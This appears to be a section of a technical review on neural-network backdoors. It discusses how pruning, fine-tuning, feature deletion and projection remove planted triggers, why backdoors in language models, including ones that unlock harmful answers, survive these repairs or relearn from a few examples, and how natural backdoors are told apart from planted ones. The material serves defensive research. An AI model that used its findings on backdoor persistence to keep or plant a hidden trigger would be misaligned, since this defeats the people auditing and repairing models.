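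With 5% of the training data, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The simple patch was the hardest backdoor to remove and still succeeded 10.9% of the time. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning did about as well on CIFAR-10, with 2.0% attack success and 92.9% clean accuracy. On road signs, the new method reduced average attack success to 2.4%, compared with 34.1% for sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test the spread-out backdoor.

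Pruning units chosen by the estimated changes worked less well than fine-tuning. This makes sense if the units are entangled, because fine-tuning can reduce a unit's influence on the attacker's class without changing its influence on other classes, whereas pruning removes both.

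## Planted triggers in language models

Xu and Koffas built their spread-out backdoor to survive pruning. Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models weren't built to do that, so they show how ordinary training stores a trigger. In the best-studied cases, training seems to add a new detector for the trigger and connect it to parts of the model that already produce the behavior the attacker wants. A defender may be able to delete the detector, but the model needs those parts for normal text.

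### Heads and features

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. Part of each layer, the MLP, consists of ordinary neurons and works on one token at a time. The rest consists of attention heads, which copy information between tokens. At position $t$, a head adds

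$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, V x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$ and $V$ is a matrix of weights that selects what to copy. The attention weights $A_{ts}$ add up to 1 and determine how much comes from each position.

Researchers can delete an attention head or a whole MLP, just as they can delete a single neuron. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) worked with whole modules and found that MLPs were the most important for the backdoor. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that some heads in a backdoored model have unusually similar attention patterns when the trigger is present, because they all focus on it.

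A newer approach deletes features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $h_j$ measures how strongly it is present. For any token, nearly all the $h_j$ are zero. Deleting a feature means setting its $h_j$ to zero, which can change many numbers in the residual stream slightly without removing any of them.

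Removing a direction instead of individual numbers could help with entanglement. Suppose French text changes two numbers in the residual stream by $(4, 4)$ and a trigger changes them by $(4, -4)$. Zeroing either number removes half of each signal, but removing the direction $(1, -1)$ deletes the trigger's signal and leaves the French one unchanged. A defender can therefore separate the two signals if she finds the right direction, even though they share both numbers.

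### Pruning half of a model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, making about 800 backdoored versions. They expected pruning to remove a backdoor before it removed general ability. A model learns its general skills from a huge variety of text and probably stores them redundantly, whereas a backdoor comes from a short, narrow round of training and might occupy only a small part of the model.

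The experiments covered five ways of pruning: deleting attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. Each method removed 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the heads, layers or weights. The test of general ability was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

One backdoor made models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Before pruning, the models answered an average of about 21% of harmful requests containing the trigger (the attack success rate). Deleting half the heads lowered this rate to about 10%, and deleting half the MLP layers lowered it to about 7%. After either change, the models scored 43% to 45% on MMLU, roughly three-quarters of their original score. Deleting half of all individual weights lowered the attack success rate to about 2%, but MMLU fell to about 30%.

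Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor occupies a sparser part of the model than general ability does, but the difference is smaller than it looks because guessing alone earns points on MMLU. The original model scored about 58%, which is 33 points above guessing, and the models with half their heads or MLP layers deleted scored 18 to 20 points above guessing. The pruned models therefore kept 55% to 61% of the original's measurable ability, while the backdoor kept 48% of its success after head pruning and 33% after MLP pruning.

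The backdoor was also weak to begin with. Even in the models where it worked best, between 0% and 45% of harmful requests succeeded without the trigger, so some of the 21% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. An attack counts as successful only if the model's answer does what the harmful request asked, and a badly damaged model might fail at that even with its backdoor intact.

Another backdoor made answers strongly negative in tone. Deleting half the heads or MLP layers reduced its success rate from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to about 44%. The attack success rate and the margin by which MMLU accuracy exceeded guessing both fell to a little under 60% of their original values, so pruning weakened the backdoor and MMLU performance about equally. With 90% of the heads or layers deleted, MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but attack success rose to between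 61% and 81%.

Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a backdoor persisting, and sometimes growing stronger, as the model degrades. That is possible, since writing in a gloomy tone takes less skill than answering an exam question correctly. But another language model judged the tone, and it may have rated broken text as negative. Testing the same pruned models without the trigger would show how much of the increase came from the backdoor.

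None of the five methods used a component's response to the trigger to decide whether to delete it. The experiment therefore compares how well backdoors and general ability withstand broad damage. A backdoor could do well in that comparison and still depend on a few attention heads that a better ranking would find.

### Triggers that use the model's language heads

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for those heads directly in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted two harmless backdoors in the original training data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

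To find the heads that carry the trigger's effect, Lasnier and colleagues ran each model on English passages followed by the real trigger and recorded every head's average output. They then ran it with a fake Latin phrase of the same length, replaced one head's output with the recorded average, and measured the change in the log probability of the first French or German token $y$:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, one head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

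A large $\Delta$ means that the head carries information about the trigger. The researchers used the same method without triggers, comparing passages in the target language with passages in English, to find the heads that ordinarily represent the output language.

They took the top ten heads from each search and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Across models and languages, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the sets shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the sets shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets would have an expected index below 0.01.

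The shared heads also do similar things whether the trigger or a French passage calls for French. In each model, the output of the head with the most overlap pointed in a similar direction in both cases, although the similarity was weak in the smallest model. Many of the same heads were important for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so the language heads weren't a by-product of planting the backdoors.

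Deleting shared heads to remove a backdoor can also make the model worse at processing ordinary language. Lasnier and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Deleting the shared German heads raised perplexity on German text more than deleting the same number of random heads did, both when the trigger called for German and when the preceding passage was already in German.

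Deleting the shared heads had almost no effect on French perplexity in the two larger models, with or without the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon's large amount of French training data gave it backup routes for producing French. If so, the deletion would do little harm but would also leave the backdoor working.

Some overlap with the language heads was likely, because the backdoor's output is ordinary French or German. Lasnier and colleagues found that the models form a representation of the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers, whereas most of the important heads are much later. A defender might therefore do better to look for the trigger before it reaches the language heads.

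### Features that detect the trigger without controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) searched for such a place in the two smaller Gaperon models. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads, the outputs of MLPs and the residual stream. They then measured how well each feature separated prompts with a trigger from ordinary translation requests and other text, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a feature that is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

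They then deleted up to ten of the highest-scoring features at a time and counted how often the model still switched language. The table gives the best results for layer 15, roughly halfway through the 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show how far the switching rate fell, in percentage points.

| Source of the features | Best F1 | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
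| MLP | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 | 92 |

All three sources contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only deleting features in the residual stream stopped the language switch. In the best French run, the rate of French answers fell from 82% to 3%, and 89% of answers were then in English. A single feature accounted for 67 of the 79 percentage points of that drop, and for German, one feature accounted for 90 of the 92 points.

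This is the strongest evidence that a trigger in a language model can have its own deletable feature, though that feature is a direction in the residual stream rather than a unit or a head. Antoun and colleagues mention earlier work which found that the French trigger's signal passes through the last token of the trigger phrase. Deleting one feature there is much more selective than corrupting everything at that token, which weakened the backdoor but also damaged normal abilities.

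The method has its own drawbacks. Inserting an autoencoder replaces the model's activations with an approximation, and two of the four residual-stream autoencoders in this comparison stopped the French switch before any features were deleted. The best results also came from autoencoders whose training data contained the trigger in about 1% of examples. When the share was 0.02%, the best deletions at the same layer lowered the French rate by only 38 points and the German rate by 2.

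Antoun and colleagues also tested a common shortcut for finding important features without deleting them one by one. It estimates each feature's influence by attribution:

$$\text{attribution}_j = h_j \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}$$

where $M$ is the total score of some common French tokens minus that of some common English ones. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, they picked out three features associated with the French trigger. On most prompts, all three were among the 20 features with the highest attribution. But deleting all three changed the rate of French answers from 71% to 77%, and strengthening any one of them on English prompts produced French at most 3% of the time.

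Their explanation is that the model has already selected French by this point, and these features reflect that selection instead of causing it. Attribution corrects for differences in scale, which was the main weakness of ranking units by how much the trigger changes their activation, but it still gave high ranks to features that had no control over the backdoor.

### Backdoors that move during training

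Further training can change how concentrated a backdoor is. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) defended models by planting two more backdoors with known triggers. The unknown backdoor then tended to merge with the new ones, and fine-tuning on correct answers removed them together.

Lin and colleagues disabled single attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, choosing heads from the layer that mattered most for each backdoor. They disabled a head by making its attention weights equal, so that it copied the same amount from every position. Before the merger, disabling one head reduced the original backdoor's attack success by 40.2% on average. After the merger, the average reduction was 93.6%, with a range from 72.4% to 99.2%, and the most important layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4.

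Before the merger, deleting any one of the reported heads reduced attack success by a similar amount, between 39.8% and 43.2%, so the backdoor probably depends on the layer as a whole rather than on one head. The head experiment also includes no measure of how each deletion affected ordinary answers, so it shows that the merged backdoor was fragile but not that it was separate from useful functions. Backdoors in language models can also return after a repair (see "What remains in a repaired network").

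### Entanglement from training alone

The labels on the poisoned examples seem to affect how much a trigger shares with ordinary features. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, planted triggers in a model that sorted news articles by topic. In some versions the poisoned articles had wrong labels, while in others the trigger appeared only in articles that already belonged to the attacker's target class, so every label was correct.

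The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the 60 features that most shifted the answer toward the attacker's class. When the backdoor was planted using wrong labels, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when a backdoored model received a triggered article, and 9 to 13 were "mixed", meaning they also responded to ordinary text. When it was planted using correct labels, 10 to 16 were active mainly on triggered articles and 23 to 26 were mixed. One mixed feature had an average activation of about 28 in a clean model on clean text and 53 when the backdoor was active.

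The count of mixed features may be too high, because that category includes every feature that didn't meet the criteria for any other category. The difference still makes sense, because when the label is correct, the article's real content also supports it, and the model has less pressure to learn a separate route from the trigger to the answer. Natural shortcuts usually come with correct labels too, so this evidence suggests they share more with valid features than the usual planted trigger does.

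Even if a backdoor has its own direction, that direction may overlap with something useful. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a single direction could represent a backdoor in the language models it tested. This direction correlated with those the models use to refuse harmful requests, so directly removing the backdoor made the models less safe. In the earlier example, if refusal changed the two numbers by $(4, 0)$ instead of $(4, 4)$, removing the trigger's direction would leave $(2, 2)$, which is half as strong along the original refusal direction. The paper's method, which protects the refusal directions during the edit, removed backdoors with little loss of safety or ability, but it needs information about the trigger.

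No attacker tried to defeat pruning in these experiments, so ordinary training is enough to produce at least some entanglement. How often it does so is much less certain. The most detailed results come from two Latin phrases in one family of models, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

A fixed, meaningless phrase is also unusually easy to keep separate from everything else. Hughes and colleagues tried a more natural trigger by training models on various phrases that refer to Joe Biden. In one model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not part of the planted trigger, also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently attached the backdoor to a broader concept of prominent American politicians. Deleting the trigger detector would then also delete some of the model's information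 about those politicians, much as deleting a water detector could impair an image network's ability to recognize a lake.

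## What remains in a repaired network

The experiments described so far measured repairs mainly by attack success rate and clean accuracy. A low attack success rate shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the network may still contain most of the rule and have lost only the last step that turned it into an answer. Clean accuracy is an average, so it can hold steady while the network gets much worse at part of its task.

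### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, proposed the backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how much of a backdoor remains after repair. They use trigger-activated change to select the units in each layer of the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger. They then run triggered images through the backdoored network, the repaired network and a clean network, and record the activations of the units at those positions in all three.

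A statistic called centered kernel alignment measures how similar two sets of activations are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is high when images that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. In layer $l$, let $r_l$ be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored networks, and $c_l$ the similarity between the clean and backdoored networks. With $N$ layers, the coefficient is

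$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{r_l - c_l}{1 - c_l}$$

The backdoored network scores 1 and the clean network scores 0. For example, if a layer has $r_l = 0.85$ and $c_l = 0.40$, it contributes $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$.

Zhu and colleagues computed the coefficient on six defenses for image classifiers, none of which uses pruning. It stayed high even where the attack success rate had dropped almost to zero. It was especially high for a method that reinitializes the network's last layer, which makes sense because this mainly cuts the connection between the backdoor's features and the answer.

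But the coefficient doesn't reliably measure the share of the backdoor that is left, for two reasons. First, centered kernel alignment ignores overall scale, so halving the activations of all the selected units would leave $r_l$ unchanged, even if the backdoor had become too weak to affect the answer. Second, a repaired network inherits its units from the backdoored one, so unit 37 probably still does much the same job in both, while unit 37 of a separately trained clean network could do something unrelated. Some of the gap between $r_l$ and $c_l$ may therefore come from the inherited units rather than the trigger.

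Zhu and colleagues supported the measure with a behavioral test, searching for a slightly altered trigger that would work on the repaired network. After repair, the original trigger succeeded 17.0% of the time and the altered one 93.9%, averaged over seven attacks and the six defenses. In most cases, repaired networks with higher coefficients were more vulnerable to altered triggers.

The control makes this result less impressive. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool almost any ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the same test succeeded 85.0% of the time against networks that had never had a backdoor, only nine points less than against the repaired ones. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the test succeeded 39.8% of the time against clean networks and 71.0% against repaired ones, and it was about 14 points on road signs. Repaired networks therefore seem more vulnerable than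 clean ones, but most of the CIFAR-10 success rate is little evidence about backdoors.

### Retraining as a test

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested repaired networks by retraining them briefly on a small set that included some triggered images. A network that has lost the backdoor should learn it no faster than a network that never had it. If the repaired network learns it much faster, the repair must have left behind something that helps the backdoor return.

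Min and colleagues retrained the network for five passes over 1,000 images, most of them clean. The number of triggered images was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. They applied the test to Adversarial Neuron Pruning and four defenses that retrain the network, using four attacks and three sets of photographs.

All five defenses had cut the attack success rate to a very low level, but retraining reversed most of that reduction in every case. Networks repaired by Adversarial Neuron Pruning regained about 82% attack success on average, and those repaired by feature shift tuning, which restarts the last layer, regained about 85%. Attack success stayed low in clean networks after the same retraining. Min and colleagues call the state of the repaired networks "superficial safety".

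A repair can pass this test. For comparison, Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on images that carried the real trigger and the correct labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the attack success rate was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after retraining. One of the five defenses that failed the test used the same idea with a reconstructed trigger, because a real defender wouldn't have the original. An approximate trigger therefore seems to be enough to lower the attack success rate, but not to make the repair last.

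To find out why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

As $t$ falls from 1 to 0, the weights move in a straight line from the repaired network to the backdoored one. With the five defenses, the attack success rate was above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. With the repair that used the real trigger, the rate stayed at 2% or less until that share passed 80%. Most defenses apparently stop as soon as the trigger fails, at weights from which a little training can restore the backdoor.

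Min and colleagues designed a defense that continues past this point. At each step it shifts the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ toward the backdoored network and trains against the error there:

$$\min_W\; L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2}\right)$$

The training set contains clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled. In the same ResNet-18 setting, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after this defense and 4.6% after retraining, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The result was less stable for a trigger that differs from image to image. With ResNet-50, the success rate of that attack returned to 14.2%.

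They also searched for changes to triggered images that would revive the backdoor without retraining. These changes raised attack success by 66 points on average in the repaired networks and had little effect on clean ones. However, the search was designed not to work on networks without a working backdoor. An earlier version had also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for fooling the network repaired with the real trigger. The retraining results are more convincing because nobody had to adjust that test to produce the difference.

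### Pruned models that relearn from a few examples

Larger models show the same behavior. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also accepts images. When a trigger was present, the model's captions contained a fixed phrase chosen by the attacker. They repaired the model in several ways, then retrained it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples.

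Fine-Pruning reduced the success rates of two patch-based attacks to 0.6% and 3.7%, but retraining on as few as 50 examples made them high again. The success rates rose just as easily after Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, but that defense had left them at 59.8% and 50.6%, so retraining had much less to undo.

Yang and colleagues looked for the remaining backdoor in the weights by comparing how poisoned and harmless training change them. Most of the main directions of the two changes lay within 30 degrees of each other, but a few were more than 70 degrees apart. Removing those few stopped all six attacks they tried. Fine-Pruning and the other older defenses had left at least 93% of the weight change along these directions, measured by its squared size. Removing the directions also made the backdoor come back much more slowly.

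But when Yang and colleagues kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the weight change, the attack rarely worked. The backdoor also needed directions that poisoned and harmless training have in common, which is a form of entanglement.

The retraining experiment has no comparison with a model that never had a backdoor, so 50 examples might be enough to teach the phrase to any model. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, include that comparison. They studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a finished language model and share online. For an input $x$, an adapter changes the output of a weight matrix $W_0$ from $W_0x$ to

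$$(W_0 + \beta BA)\,x$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed scale. In these experiments $A$ reduced the input to eight numbers and $B$ expanded them again, so each adapter had eight channels per matrix. A defender can prune a channel, or she can use projection, which removes one direction from the adapter's output.

Fu and Gao mainly tested projection. In a model with half a billion parameters, projecting out the direction that responded most to added phrases reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero. They also tested two pruning methods. With the one modeled on Fine-Pruning, deleting one channel left attack success at 49.2%, and deleting four removed the backdoor. With the one modeled on Adversarial Neuron Pruning, deleting one channel left it at 28.7%, and deleting two removed the backdoor. They then merged each repaired adapter into the model, attached a fresh adapter and trained the new one on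 five triggered examples.

| Starting point | Attack success after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, one direction | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning style, four of eight channels deleted | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning style, two of eight channels deleted | 100% | 100% |
| Projection repeated six times | 0% | 100% |
| Original model, never backdoored | 0% | 100% |
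| Adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 41.7% |

After projection or pruning, one pass over five examples completely restored the backdoor, while the same pass had no effect on the original model. The error on those examples during the pass was also much lower for the repaired model (0.40 compared with 2.27). This is good evidence that both kinds of repair left some trace of the backdoor. But the advantage disappeared after two passes, which taught the backdoor to the original model as well. Most of these results come from only 12 test prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

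The backdoor returns more slowly when repeated projection leaves less of the trigger's effect. One round left 58.3% of the trigger's original effect on the adapter's output, and six rounds left 12.4%. Attack success after one relearning pass fell from 100% to 75% with three rounds of projection, 8.3% with five and zero with six. To check whether the adapter's size was responsible, Fu and Gao scrambled a poisoned adapter without changing its size, and it relearned the backdoor no faster than the original model. When they added noise that more than doubled the size of a poisoned adapter, the backdoor still returned in one pass.

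The harmless adapter resisted retraining better than a model with no adapter, although neither had ever contained the backdoor. Fu and Gao attribute this to useful directions that oppose the new training, because scrambling the adapter removed the resistance. Slow relearning in these tests can therefore mean that the network has learned something that competes with the backdoor. This may also be why the repair with the real trigger did so well in the 2024 experiments, since it explicitly taught the network to answer correctly when the trigger was present.

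Entanglement limits how much a repair can safely remove. Fu and Gao repaired their adapters with a version of the method from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, which protects useful directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between the trigger's main direction and the main useful direction, protecting the useful one leaves a share $\cos^2\theta$ of the trigger's signal in place. In adapters with only eight channels, the two directions overlapped enough that this share averaged 55%, and the backdoor still worked 27.5% of the time before any retraining.

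### Damage that the average hides

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* proposed a fine-tuning defense that pushes the weights away from the backdoored network. In a later test on CIFAR-100, this defense cut an attack's success rate to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.7 points, but accuracy on at least one class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions.

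The test comes from Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, who distinguish overall clean accuracy from the preservation of what the network could do before. They measure preservation for each class. If $A_c$ is the accuracy on clean images of class $c$, the preservation loss is

$$D_c = \max\big(A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}},\; 0\big)$$

They report the largest of these losses and the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of the classes.

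Overall accuracy hides such losses in two ways. With $C$ classes of equal size, a loss of $\delta$ points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only $\delta/C$ points, so a 50-point loss in one of 100 classes lowers it by half a point. Gains in other classes can also cancel the loss completely.

Song and colleagues gave the defenses favorable conditions. They ran each defense at several strengths, discarded the versions with an attack success rate above 10%, and kept the remaining version with the highest clean accuracy. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, averaged over the repetitions that met the 10% limit.

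| Images and attack | Defense | Change in clean accuracy | Loss in worst-affected fifth | Loss in worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | Fine-Pruning | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | −1.2 | 8.8 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | −2.1 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | Fine-tuning only | −0.6 | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | Fine-Pruning | −0.6 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
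| CIFAR-100, patch | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | −1.9 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, warped image | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | +2.2 | 4.3 | 16.7 |

Some of these losses would probably occur without any special damage. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changes whether the network is right on 20 images in every class, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The net change in a class then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 points, and the class with the largest loss out of 100 would lose about 11 points by chance. The losses after Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-100 aren't much larger than that, and they resemble the losses after ordinary fine-tuning.

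The attacker's class lost 52 points, which chance can't explain, and it was the worst-affected class in all three repetitions. Entanglement would produce this pattern, because a unit that supports the answer "airplane" for triggered images may also support it for images of airplanes. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defense, the attacker's class was never the worst affected.

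Different defenses also tended to damage different classes. Song and colleagues compared the worst-affected classes for each pair of defenses and found a median Jaccard index of 0.22. A defender therefore can't find out in advance which classes to watch.

Class accuracy is still an average, so it can hide losses within a class. This matters for Waterbirds, where the vulnerable group, waterbirds on land, is only part of one class. If pruning lowered accuracy on that group from 60% to 30%, accuracy on all waterbirds would fall by about 1.5 points and overall accuracy by about 0.35, in a test set with the same proportions as the training set. Worst-group accuracy would show the loss (see "The same kind of pruning applied to natural shortcuts").

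Preserved accuracy is also harder to interpret for natural shortcuts. A backdoored network's correct answers on clean images don't depend on the trigger, so losing them is always damage from the repair. A Waterbirds network, however, may get a duck right only because the duck is on a lake. If pruning the water detectors makes it get that duck wrong, the network has lost an answer it reached for an invalid reason, so some loss of accuracy on typical images may show that the pruning worked.

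### Shortcuts that can return without an attacker

In the retraining tests, the backdoor returned because researchers supplied triggered examples with the attacker's label. Clean data contains no such examples, but fine-tuning a pruned network on it can still sometimes revive a backdoor.

A natural shortcut can probably return without anyone deliberately restoring it. If somebody prunes the water detectors from a Waterbirds network and then fine-tunes it on ordinary training data, nearly all the waterbirds in that data will again be on water. The fine-tuning that Fine-Pruning uses to restore accuracy would therefore be a retraining test, with far more than five examples. Any later training on new photographs of ducks would probably have the same effect.

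This is an inference from the backdoor experiments, none of which retrained a network after removing a natural shortcut, but the adapter results give a reason to take it seriously. Even the most thorough projection only returned the model to the state of one that had never learned the backdoor, and a model in that state learned it in two passes. A network with no trace of the water shortcut would be in much the same position as the untrained network that first learned the shortcut from these photographs.

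How quickly the shortcut returns may depend on what else the network has learned. If the pruned network can already recognize the bird, it makes few errors on the new data and gains little by relearning the background. If it relied on the background because it had no good detector for birds, it will make large errors after pruning, and relearning the background may be the easiest way to reduce them.

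The repair that survived retraining in the 2024 experiments used triggered images with correct labels. The nearest equivalent for Waterbirds is correctly labeled images of birds on the wrong background. The training set has few of these, but more would be easy to make by pasting birds onto backgrounds.

A second network, trained on birds with evenly mixed backgrounds, could serve as the control for a retraining test. Researchers could retrain it and the pruned network on the ordinary data and compare how quickly each begins to rely on water. For shortcuts such as hospital markings on X-rays, they would first have to find or create images in which the markings don't correlate with the diagnosis, so that they could train a control network that never learned the shortcut.

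## Triggers that nobody planted

Networks that nobody has attacked can have triggers too. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pasted a patch 25 pixels wide into the corner of hummingbird photographs, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier labelled 78% of them as juncos, a kind of sparrow. The patch looked like a junco's eyes and beak.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a normally trained network that someone can exploit with one fixed change to the input. People still recognize the original class in the changed image, but the network assigns it to another. This definition depends only on what the trigger does, so it covers two things that a defender should treat very differently.

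### Incidental features and class features

Some natural backdoors come from incidental features, objects or patterns that happen to occur with a class in the training data, such as the snow behind the huskies or the tokens in the pneumonia X-rays. These features are natural shortcuts. Other natural backdoors come from class features, which are valid signs of the class, like the junco's beak. Pasting that beak onto a hummingbird can produce a wrong answer, but the network was right to learn that juncos have such beaks, so class features are not shortcuts.

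The literature often mixes the two. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) gives two examples of naturally occurring backdoors, and both are class features. Adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other things makes a network more likely to answer "deer". Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a network answer "tennis ball", which is hardly a mistake, since the photograph now contains one.

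This distinction matters for pruning. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a junco a junco score of 9 and a hummingbird score of 4. If 6 of the 9 points come from a beak detector and 3 from the plumage, deleting the beak detector stops the pasted beak from working as a trigger. But it also lowers the junco score to 3, so the network classifies the real junco as a hummingbird. If instead 6 points come from the bird and 3 from a photographer's watermark, deleting the watermark detector lowers the junco score to 6, which is still above the hummingbird score, so the network still classifies the photograph correctly.

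The beak detector has only one function, detecting beaks, and both the trigger and the valid answer depend on it. This makes it different from an entangled unit, which has two functions, so a more precise method might remove one and keep the other. To resist the pasted patch, the network would have to check whether the beak belongs to the rest of the bird, and deleting units can't add that ability.

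Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect natural backdoors between classes that look alike and think these can hardly be removed. A natural backdoor between classes that don't look alike suggests that the dataset contains too much of some feature, and better data may help. They also report that planted backdoors are easier to mitigate than natural ones.

### Natural backdoors in clean competition networks

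Natural backdoors became a practical problem in TrojAI, a competition run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. Contestants received clean and backdoored networks and had to identify the backdoored ones. Liu and colleagues found that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in the second round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

These networks classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto photographs. In one clean network, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the center. A scanner called ABS, which searches for a small patch that changes one class into another, found a patch resembling one of the symbols and reported a backdoor. The patch was clearly a class feature, because only the symbol distinguished the two signs.

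The 40% figure depends on how large a patch the scanner may use. With a limit of 900 pixels, ABS flagged 218 of the 552 clean networks, or 39%. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, it could flag more than 400. Contestants couldn't just use a low limit, because the planted polygon triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Replacing 80% of an image with a picture from another class will change almost any network's answer, so the share of networks with natural backdoors depends partly on what researchers count as a small change.

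The program's organizers studied this problem separately. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that a clean network can learn false correlations because its training data are a biased sample. A detector may mistake the resulting weakness for an attack. An adversary could also exploit the weakness by adding the right feature to an input, without touching the training data.

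### Comparing the units behind a trigger

Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to tell natural triggers from planted ones. They reasoned that a natural trigger should work through the same units that normally separate the two classes, whereas a planted trigger should work through different units.

Let $g(x)$ be the activations of one layer and $h$ the rest of the network, so that $h(g(x))$ is the network's answer. For a victim class $V$ (such as hummingbirds) and a target class $T$ (such as juncos), they look for a mask $M$ that gives each unit a value between 0 and 1. The mask should be as small as possible while meeting two conditions:

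$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_V) + M\odot g(x_T)\big) = T$$

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_V) + (1-M)\odot g(x_T)\big) = V$$

The first condition means that copying the masked units' activations from a junco to a hummingbird produces the answer "junco". The second means that copying them the other way produces "hummingbird".

The second condition is necessary because a trigger can work by suppressing the signs of a hummingbird instead of adding signs of a junco. In one clean network, Liu and colleagues used only the first condition to compute a mask for the two classes and another for the trigger. These masks had only one unit in common, even though the trigger was natural, whereas masks that met both conditions had many in common.

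The full test computes one mask $M_1$ between the two classes and another, $M_2$, between victim images with and without the trigger. It counts the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_j \min(M_{1,j}, M_{2,j}) > \beta\, \min\Big(\sum_j M_{1,j},\; \sum_j M_{2,j}\Big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose $M_1$ selects five units and $M_2$ selects four, with three in common. If $\beta = 0.5$, the overlap of 3 exceeds $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, so the trigger counts as natural. With only one unit in common, the trigger would count as planted by this test. Because the search can find different units that do the same job, a trigger also counts as natural if each mask works in place of the other.

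The table shows how many networks ABS flagged with and without the test.

| Networks | Backdoored networks flagged, ABS alone | Clean networks flagged, ABS alone | Backdoored networks flagged, with EX-RAY | Clean networks flagged, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygon triggers | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 198 of 276 | 19 of 552 |
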